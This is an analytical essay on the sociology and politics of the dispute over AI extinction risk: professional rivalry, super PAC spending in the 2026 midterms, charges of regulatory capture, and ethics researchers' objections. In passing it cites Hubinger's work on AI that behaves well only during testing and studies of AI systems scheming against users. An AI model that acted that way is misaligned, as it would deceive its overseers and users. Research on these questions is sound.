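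The clearest signs of professional rivalry are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers from AI safety ignore mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics joined the newcomers anyway, because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

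Prestige attracts allies as well as rivals. Applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. If competition were the main cause of hostility, academics should have become more hostile over those years, but Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work, reports that many became more interested. Nobody has measured the hostility over time, so the field's growth may have made some academics friendlier and others more hostile.

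### People who stand at different distances from the technology

Besides status, people's distance from the technology may also explain why groups of experts disagree about AI. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed that confidence in a technology is highest at a middle distance from it. In his account, the people who produce the knowledge have some doubts because they see its weak points. People who are loyal to the technology but only use or manage it have the fewest doubts, and those who feel alienated from it or are committed to a rival have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the loyal users are in the trough.

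This seems to fit Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees at AI developers worry more than others. It also seems to fit Gartner's poll, in which chief information officers, who buy and manage technology, were calm. But researchers in companies were about as likely as those in universities to name existential risk as their main worry, and the former insiders who laughed at Coxon's warning had also been close to the technology.

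MacKenzie's certainty trough is hard to apply to AI because an expert can doubt two different things. An engineer who sees a model fail every day might doubt that it will ever become superintelligent, and so become a skeptic. Another who sees the same failures might doubt that anyone will be able to control a more capable model. The trough fits both equally well. Still, it is a useful alternative to the status explanation because it doesn't require anyone to be jealous or ashamed. People at different distances from a technology may honestly see different things, although this explains their disagreement better than their insults.

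### The junior researcher and the Nobel laureate

Coxon and Hinton gave similar warnings in the same week of September 2026. Coxon was 27 and little known, while Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, so comparing the reactions to them is a rough test of how much credentials matter.

Coxon's rank quickly became an issue. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a "junior researcher" resigning had set off such a debate. He suggested that Coxon and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". That is a strange description of Hubinger, who leads a team and was the lead author of a widely cited 2019 paper on how an AI system could behave well only during testing.

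Someone else called Coxon an entry-level employee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, thought this was absurd, since Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Marcus doesn't believe Coxon's prediction. He accepts that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think, because he had worked with them, but says he had no special knowledge of how a machine might kill every human being, which depends on subjects such as war as well as on computing. This is a much better use of a person's background than a remark about age, because it identifies which claims the background supports.

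Ball conceded that nobody could call Hinton a foot soldier, but he didn't find Hinton's warning any more persuasive. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter was stunned, and Ball wrote that the AI industry had "groomed" people for years to respond in this way. He also complained that Stephen Hawking's warnings had received "guru-like gravitas". Ball seems to think that a young researcher has too little standing and that a famous scientist gets too much respect.

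Ball's consistent objection is that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best what it will do to the world. The linguist Emily Bender, whom he quotes, similarly lamented "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. This is boundary work in the opposite direction, with writers and academics from other fields telling engineers that the future of society is outside their expertise.

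Andrew Ng's reaction in 2023 offers a little evidence about Bengio as well. Ng's skeptical letter was respectful toward several signatories of the statement on extinction, including Hinton and Bengio. When he later became suspicious of motives, he blamed large technology companies. The signatories' reputations may have made Ng more courteous toward them, though he still disagreed.

A lack of credentials doesn't seem to be the main cause of the hostility, since these two men had credentials and still met it. Hinton escaped the remarks about rank, but Ball found another reason to distrust the warning. Credentials seem to change the form of the hostility more than they reduce it, though a handful of reactions is too few to show how common this is.

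### Motives on both sides

People can also gain status by warning about AI. Marcus says that "Doomers" are fabulous at getting publicity and funding, and his examples include two bestselling books and the pause letter. Coxon was on television with Anderson Cooper within days of resigning. He also gave up stock by leaving. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, and Mint reported that he left after four. Someone who gives up money may still enjoy the attention, and may also be telling the truth.

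Knowing why people hold a view doesn't settle whether they are right. An engineer who resents Yudkowsky may have found a flaw in his argument, and a researcher who loves being on television may have found a danger. When the steps of an argument are spelled out, as in Stuart Russell's coffee robot example, anyone can check them without knowing anything about Russell.

Motives matter more when the audience has to take someone's word. Few people can check what engineers say to each other in private, or where an estimate of a 10 percent risk came from, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain. It is just as reasonable to ask this of an engineer who says the risk is zero.

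Suspicion about motives can also help when it leads to a claim that people can check. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who studied claims that AI systems scheme against their users. The group worried that a tight-knit community, sincerely concerned about AI, might over-interpret the evidence, much as researchers who taught apes sign language had done fifty years earlier. Other researchers can test that suspicion by re-examining the experiments.

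Yampolskiy's account of skeptics is less careful. He sorts them into six types:

- people who aren't experts
- experts in the wrong part of AI
- professional skeptics, who question everything
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who know only weak versions of the argument
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

The last type includes researchers whose reputation, funding and prestige depend on AI. The risk researcher Seth Baum has suggested that it also includes people who reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Some skeptics surely fit each description. But all six types explain how a person came to be wrong, and none describes someone who knows the subject, has read the best arguments and still finds them weak. Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to do that.

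He does call skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", and he spends most of the paper answering their objections rather than diagnosing the skeptics themselves. He also allows that doubt about future superintelligence is skepticism and not denial, because the evidence is weaker than for the risks of existing systems. Yet he defines denial as contradicting the "scientific consensus on AI risk", and when skeptics claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that truth isn't decided by vote. It is inconsistent to use expert agreement against the skeptics and then dismiss it as irrelevant when they cite it.

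Katja Grace of AI Impacts takes the risk seriously and knows the literature well, but the doubts about extinction in her essay don't fit any of the six types on the list.

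## How far does commercial interest explain the attacks, and the warnings?

People on both sides of the argument about extinction accuse each other of speaking for money. Critics of the warnings say that AI companies frighten the public to sell products or shut out competitors. People who give the warnings reply that companies and investors pay for the attacks to avoid regulation. Both sides include people with fortunes at stake, so pointing to a financial interest doesn't show which side is right. A more useful test is to work out what each interest would lead people to do and check whether they do it.

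### What regulation could cost

Federal safety requirements could reduce AI companies' profits by slowing the release of new models or by making companies change how their products perform, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Sam Altman thinks slower progress is worth it, but he acknowledged in September that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) carry significant costs, as Raj (2026) reported in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*. Delays would also come at a bad time, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that could be among the largest ever.

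Investors share the worry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenAI, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* counts the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among the largest investors in AI companies.

A commercial interest like this should lead companies and investors to spend money opposing binding rules, accept voluntary ones, and target politicians who can pass laws. It gives them much less reason to care about a philosopher's argument or a professor's p(doom), at least until the public starts to listen.

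Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has behaved roughly as this predicts. Reuters reports that he signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits companies to work with independent auditors. He and his wife, Anna, had already given $25 million to a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman has written that being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation. He may sincerely prefer voluntary rules, but they are also cheaper for companies than binding ones.

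### Two political networks

The Brockmans funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the network started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties.

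Federal filings show that the network received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) adds that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says reporters at the news site NOTUS called that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

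Supporters of stricter rules have a network too. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, half of the $80 million that Scripps News says the nonprofit has raised. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, but the condition has limited effect because that money can pay for the group's other work and free other donations for campaigns.

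NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the November 2026 midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
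| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The network that wanted more regulation spent more campaign money than the one that wanted less, so anyone who treats such spending as proof of bad faith would have to apply that standard to both.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The state bill would require AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. When Bores ran for Congress, the network said in its first ad against him that the bill would "crush innovation" and cost jobs.

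The ad also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. Investors' money clearly paid for hostility in this case, in the form of the complaint about Bankman-Fried. The complaint about innovation is disagreement, regardless of who funded it.

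Bores lost the June primary by about four points. The spending may not have decided the result, because the governor and the retiring congressman had endorsed the winner, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Some observers thought the attacks even helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry.

Most of the money bought more ordinary campaign ads. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. One committee in Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also changed their tone toward Trump to suit the voters they wanted to reach. Such ads may win a future lawmaker's goodwill, but they do not portray existential-risk researchers as frauds.

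### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's 41 wins are less impressive given where the candidates ran. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost.

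The most expensive loss was in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks trying to save Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Democrats won across the country that night, so the defeat isn't good evidence of how voters felt about AI money.

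Winning candidates did not always adopt their backers' views either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the network doesn't need support from every lawmaker it helps. As its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and blocking a bill takes far fewer.

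Other industry money is harder to follow. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state AI rules (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* put the PAC's expected budget at about $65 million.

The same Fox News report described Innovation Council Action, which Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, founded to support the president's AI agenda. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser, welcomed the group. It planned to spend more than $100 million and had prepared a scorecard that ranked lawmakers by how closely they agreed with Trump on AI.

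Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that the group had spent anything on federal elections, or on ads at Meta or Google. The group's YouTube video about American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson insisted earlier reporting on its spending and structure was accurate. The group does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $100 million exists or whether AI companies supplied it.

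Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had called concerns about AI safety, job losses and data centers' energy use "hoaxes" on web pages it later took down.

### Ten thousand tweets

The campaign filings contain little information about who insults existential-risk researchers online. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was doing so in September 2026. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another connected AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticized METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems. Some were ordinary policy arguments,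 such as the claim that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had been around for some time, and all spiked after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Dario Amodei's essay four days later also contributed, because it proposed giving METR more access to AI companies.

He concludes that much of the backlash came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. But some of the most frequent posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known connection to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype, a message that an industry campaign would be unlikely to fund.

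Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics with Tyler Johnston* discusses OpenAI's subpoena of his organization. In his article, he is open about his sympathies, but he also concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

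The sampling is a bigger problem than the author's sympathies. Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so the data can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. The spike is also weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's posts reached so many people so quickly that sincere critics would have responded that week too. Posts supporting Coxon must have surged as well, but the analysis has no comparable sample of them. A better test would start with all posts about AI risk, including friendly ones, then look for shared wording or payments.

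Johnston's earlier *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), published in January, pointed out suspicious similarities in the wording of posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Even if those posts were proven to be part of a campaign, it would concern chip sales, not extinction.

His September analysis does show that organizations funded by AI investors joined in the attacks under their own names, so commercial money supports some of the hostility. Nobody knows how much of the hostility would disappear without that money.

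Companies have also challenged their critics more directly. In October 2025, Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had questioned the motives of groups that promote AI safety. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to the Midas Project and to Encode, another group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

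Whether or not one accepts that explanation, a small nonprofit that has to hand over its communications bears a burden for criticizing a large company. Only a party with lawyers and a lawsuit, rather than strangers on the internet, can impose that burden.

### The charge that extinction talk is marketing

Critics make two commercial charges against people who warn about AI, and often conflate them. One is that talk of extinction advertises the product, and the other is that it helps big companies obtain rules that hurt their competitors. These motives would lead to different behavior, because a company seeking publicity needs loud warnings but would prefer no rules, while one trying to shut out competitors needs rules strict enough to hurt them.

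The charge that the warnings are marketing begins with the fair observation that a machine capable of ending humanity must be capable of a great deal else. An investor who hears that Claude's successors might take over the world could reasonably conclude that they will also be able to do an accountant's job. HR NEWS describes Anthropic's planned stock listing as an attempt at the largest debut in history, and a company planning such a listing benefits if people think its technology is the most important thing on earth.

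Ball makes a subtler version of the charge. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things most people can't understand, and that the supposed danger of AI flatters them because it comes from their own special genius. He adds that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. No amount of evidence that the warnings are sincere would refute this version, because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. It also leaves open whether the danger is real.

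Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, which would count against the cruder version. He cites a series of interviews on the subject that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, conducted with current and former employees of AI companies. By his account, former employees tend to be the ones who talk. Current ones are discouraged, mostly by workplace culture and sometimes because they can't get permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies that wanted to spread the story wouldn't censor it, and that worried employees wouldn't keep having to resign to tell it.

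Robert O'Callahan, for example, recently resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His team there was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. Google gained nothing obvious from his resignation. Coxon gave up stock by leaving when he did.

The silence of current employees is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests. Most large companies restrict what their staff say in public, and one that is about to sell shares has legal reasons to be stricter. A company might let its chief executive discuss the end of the world in a polished essay but object to a 27-year-old employee doing so on X. The restrictions are therefore evidence against the idea that employees like Coxon were following a marketing plan, but they don't rule out that the executives were.

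The warnings also seem unlikely to sell anything to the general public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". By Election Day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Senator Jon Ossoff used the warnings against the industry in his victory speech, saying that "tech titans" build bunkers while warning of extinction. Investors and corporate customers may react differently, so a company could lose public support and still impress them.

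The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is weakest against people who have nothing to sell. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* eight years before ChatGPT's release. PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to stop companies from building the most advanced systems, so they are unlikely to be promoting those systems.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests, for instance by keeping competitors out. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, accuses Amodei of trying to create an AI cartel. It argues that his proposals would impose costs that smaller competitors could not afford, and that companies which raced ahead when there were few rules now want to stop others from doing the same. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging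 the government to regulate them, and compared their campaign to a "Trojan horse" that might protect established firms.

*Far Left NGOs Invaded the Texas GOP Convention to Spread False Claims*, by the pseudonymous commentator amuseonx, cites precedents from the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued that big railroad and meatpacking companies helped write the regulations of their day because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. The article is fiercely partisan, but the mechanism it describes doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

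This charge fits Anthropic best. It supports stricter rules than OpenAI, including state laws in New York and California, and provides half of Public First Action's budget. HR NEWS reports that Public First also favors export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Limits on the pace of progress could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they begin. The Dossier complains that the outside evaluators would come from the same social circle as the companies' own safety staff, and that Dustin Moskovitz, one of the biggest donors to AI safety groups, was an early investor in Anthropic. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending and has no sympathy for Leading the Future, also notes the criticism that Anthropic promotes policies that would help its business.

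In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Public First, which Anthropic funds, opposes doing that. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

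The leaked bill's mild rules look more like the work of a company that expects regulation and wants it to be bearable. That suggests self-interest, but a company trying to crush small competitors, as the capture charge claims, would ask for demanding rules. The RAISE Act, which Leading the Future fought and Public First's favored candidate wrote, doesn't fit that charge well either, because it exempts companies with $100 million or less in revenue.

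A larger problem for the regulatory capture explanation is that much of the industry opposes the rules it is supposed to be seeking. OpenAI's president and its investors fund the campaign against strict rules, and Meta has its own super PAC. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but later said there was "a lot of daylight" between their companies on regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. He favors lighter regulation, and he called it unacceptable for a single lab to control the technology in the name of safety. So capture could explain Anthropic's behavior, but hardly that of "Big Tech" as a whole.

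Vance's question also has an innocent answer. A company that believes AI is dangerous will lose customers and staff if it slows down alone, because they will go to companies that don't slow down. It therefore has good reason to ask for rules that bind everybody. A company that wants to protect its lead would make the same request, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. Better evidence includes which companies the rules exempt, who chooses the evaluators, and whether the company accepts costs before the law requires it to.

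### Why small and open developers object

Some opponents of AI regulation have a better claim to sincerity than a venture capital firm. Developers of open-source (or "open-weight") models have reason to fear even safety rules that aren't meant to hurt them.

One reason small AI companies might oppose regulation is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose that audits and lawyers cost an AI company $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but a third for one that brings in $15 million. Different rules in every state would multiply the cost. Marc Andreessen calls such a patchwork "a startup killer", according to The Dossier. He is not neutral, but a founder with six employees and no lawyer could make the same objection without being prompted by a lobbyist.

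Open developers also give up control when they publish a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct mistakes and switch it off, but a developer can do none of this once thousands of people have downloaded the model. A law that holds developers responsible for what others do to their models is therefore much harder on open developers.

In *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, sayerji (2026) objects that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would, according to a summary of the bill, cover any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities, and that offenders could face 20 years in prison. The writer is hostile to the bill and has since corrected the headline's claim, because ControlAI was only consulted on the American bill. But the objection to that phrase is serious, because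 a developer can't know what strangers will add to a model after its release.

An exemption for small companies solves only part of the problem. Many small developers build on free models that much larger companies release. If regulation led those companies to stop releasing them, the small developers would suffer despite being exempt.

Large companies know how sympathetic this argument is. The Dossier reports that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce were among the corporations that warned Congress against blanket restrictions on open-weight models. Some of them profit from open models, so the small developer's honest fear also gives them a good argument. But Raj reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the company's position is not simply anti-safety.

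*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, argues more broadly against frightening people about technology. It says oil companies worked for years to create fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting rules held back a safer source of energy. The parallel is imperfect because the oil companies were attacking a rival's product, while AI companies are describing their own. It would fit better if a company with closed models exaggerated the danger of open ones. Still, the nuclear example shows how a commercial campaign can spread a fear that most people come to hold sincerely.

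### Who held these beliefs before the money arrived?

A financial interest can cause a belief, as when an engineer persuades herself that the product she is paid to build is safe. People with a financial interest can also pay to spread a belief that others already hold for their own reasons. The campaign filings are strong evidence of spending to influence policy, but almost no evidence of why people came to hold their views.

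The insults, the warnings and the public's fear all predate the recent money, so it can't have created them, though it may have amplified them. Roman Yampolskiy published his list of skeptics' insults in 2021, four years before Leading the Future existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger two decades before Anthropic had a product. Nearly half of Americans already feared AI could end the human race when YouGov asked in 2023, before either political network had bought any ads.

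Anthropic's founders seem to have started the company because they were worried about AI. The Los Angeles Times recounts that they left OpenAI because they were concerned that it had become less focused on developing AI safely. Commercial interest may still have influenced what they concluded from that worry. The view that AI is dangerous, so careful people should be among those who build it, is convenient for anyone who owns an AI company. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares started from much the same fear and concluded that nobody should build it.

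Both sides now pay to take their views to new audiences. Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Center for AI Safety staff helped create Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI among conservatives, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. People who adopt these views may still be sincere, whether they are conservatives who join a campaign or strangers who repeat an insult that began with an investor's publicist.

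A claim deserves more trust when the person making it loses something by it, or at least gains nothing. By that standard, a skeptic with no stake in the industry, such as Ball, is more credible than Leading the Future, and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, is more credible than Amodei. Some people have also acted against their apparent interest on regulation. Many of OpenAI's employees own stock that light regulation could make more valuable, yet NDTV Profit reports that the campaign against Bores was followed by a massive backlash among them, and that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

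## Why do many AI ethics researchers object to talk of extinction?

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers are among the harshest critics of extinction warnings. They want stricter rules for the AI industry and have spent years documenting the harm its products do. They object that speculation about future machines draws attention, money and legislation away from people AI is hurting now. They also think such speculation lets companies decide what counts as the problem.

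In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's pause letter supported its case by citing the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

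They also objected to how the letter assigned responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. A story about a machine that turns on humanity leaves those people out. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

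In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru recalled that many AI researchers used to laugh at talk of dangerous superintelligence, so she could avoid the people who believed in it. Later those people were at the forefront of the field's funding, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She competes with them for attention and money, so she has a stake in this, but she was also well placed to notice the change.

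Other critics extend the objection to poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries rank extinction as the most important risk.

Ball's 2026 essay argues that the real problem with the warnings is their framing, not their probabilities. In his view, the industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and treating technical progress almost as a law of nature. People who accept those terms ask how to survive superintelligence and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of executives who warn about AI while building it, but it doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares or ControlAI, who say nobody should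 build superintelligence.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The objection combines three claims: that attention is limited, that talk of extinction uses it up, and that somebody intends this. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the clearest case that lawmaking and funding are limited. Responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023, they write that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year and that funders have to choose what to support. They point out that an asteroid could also end humanity, yet societies spend little on preventing a strike and far more on clean energy. They want research on extinction to continue, but to rank below problems that already exist.

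Attention is surely limited, but the amount that goes to AI isn't fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, compares two possibilities. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, whatever one gains the other loses. But alarm about extinction might also make people care more about AI's effects in general, and enough of that interest could reach AI ethics to leave it better off. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, says only evidence can settle which happens.

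Bender sees the distraction as deliberate. She told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her account can't explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell, and neither can the charge that the warnings are marketing.

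Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give another reason to doubt that AI companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms. They find that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if the companies were trying to hide those harms. They accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google, so at least one senior figure at a large AI company has publicly asked people to worry less about extinction and more about surveillance and disinformation.

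### What happened when people read about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

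One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

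The extinction headlines did affect their readers. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
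|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as the one observed, and researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses. The only result that favors the critics, the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact, narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

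So a few headlines about extinction don't seem to make readers care less about bias or misinformation. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems that AI ethics researchers study.

But participants in these experiments didn't have to choose between the risks. They could rate both extinction and bias at 9 out of 10, while an editor has limited space on the front page and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments also measured reactions to a single reading, not to years of coverage. And the critics worry at least as much about officials and funders as about newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

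### Money, headlines and laws

Nobody seems to have traced research grants to see whether money for extinction risk came out of budgets for AI ethics. The closest evidence is a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which Häggström summarizes. Grunewald looked at several signs of attention and resources for AI ethics after the two open letters that spring, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. Critics had feared the opposite, but the increase can't show that the letters helped, because ChatGPT had just made everything about AI more prominent. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT also explains much of the investment that critics blame on talk of extinction.

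Counts of published papers don't suggest that AI ethics has been displaced either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and found 2,959 purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety and 609 that mixed the two. Two of the twelve conferences specialize in AI ethics, which raises the ethics count. Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding, since a project on language models can cost far more than a study of hiring software.

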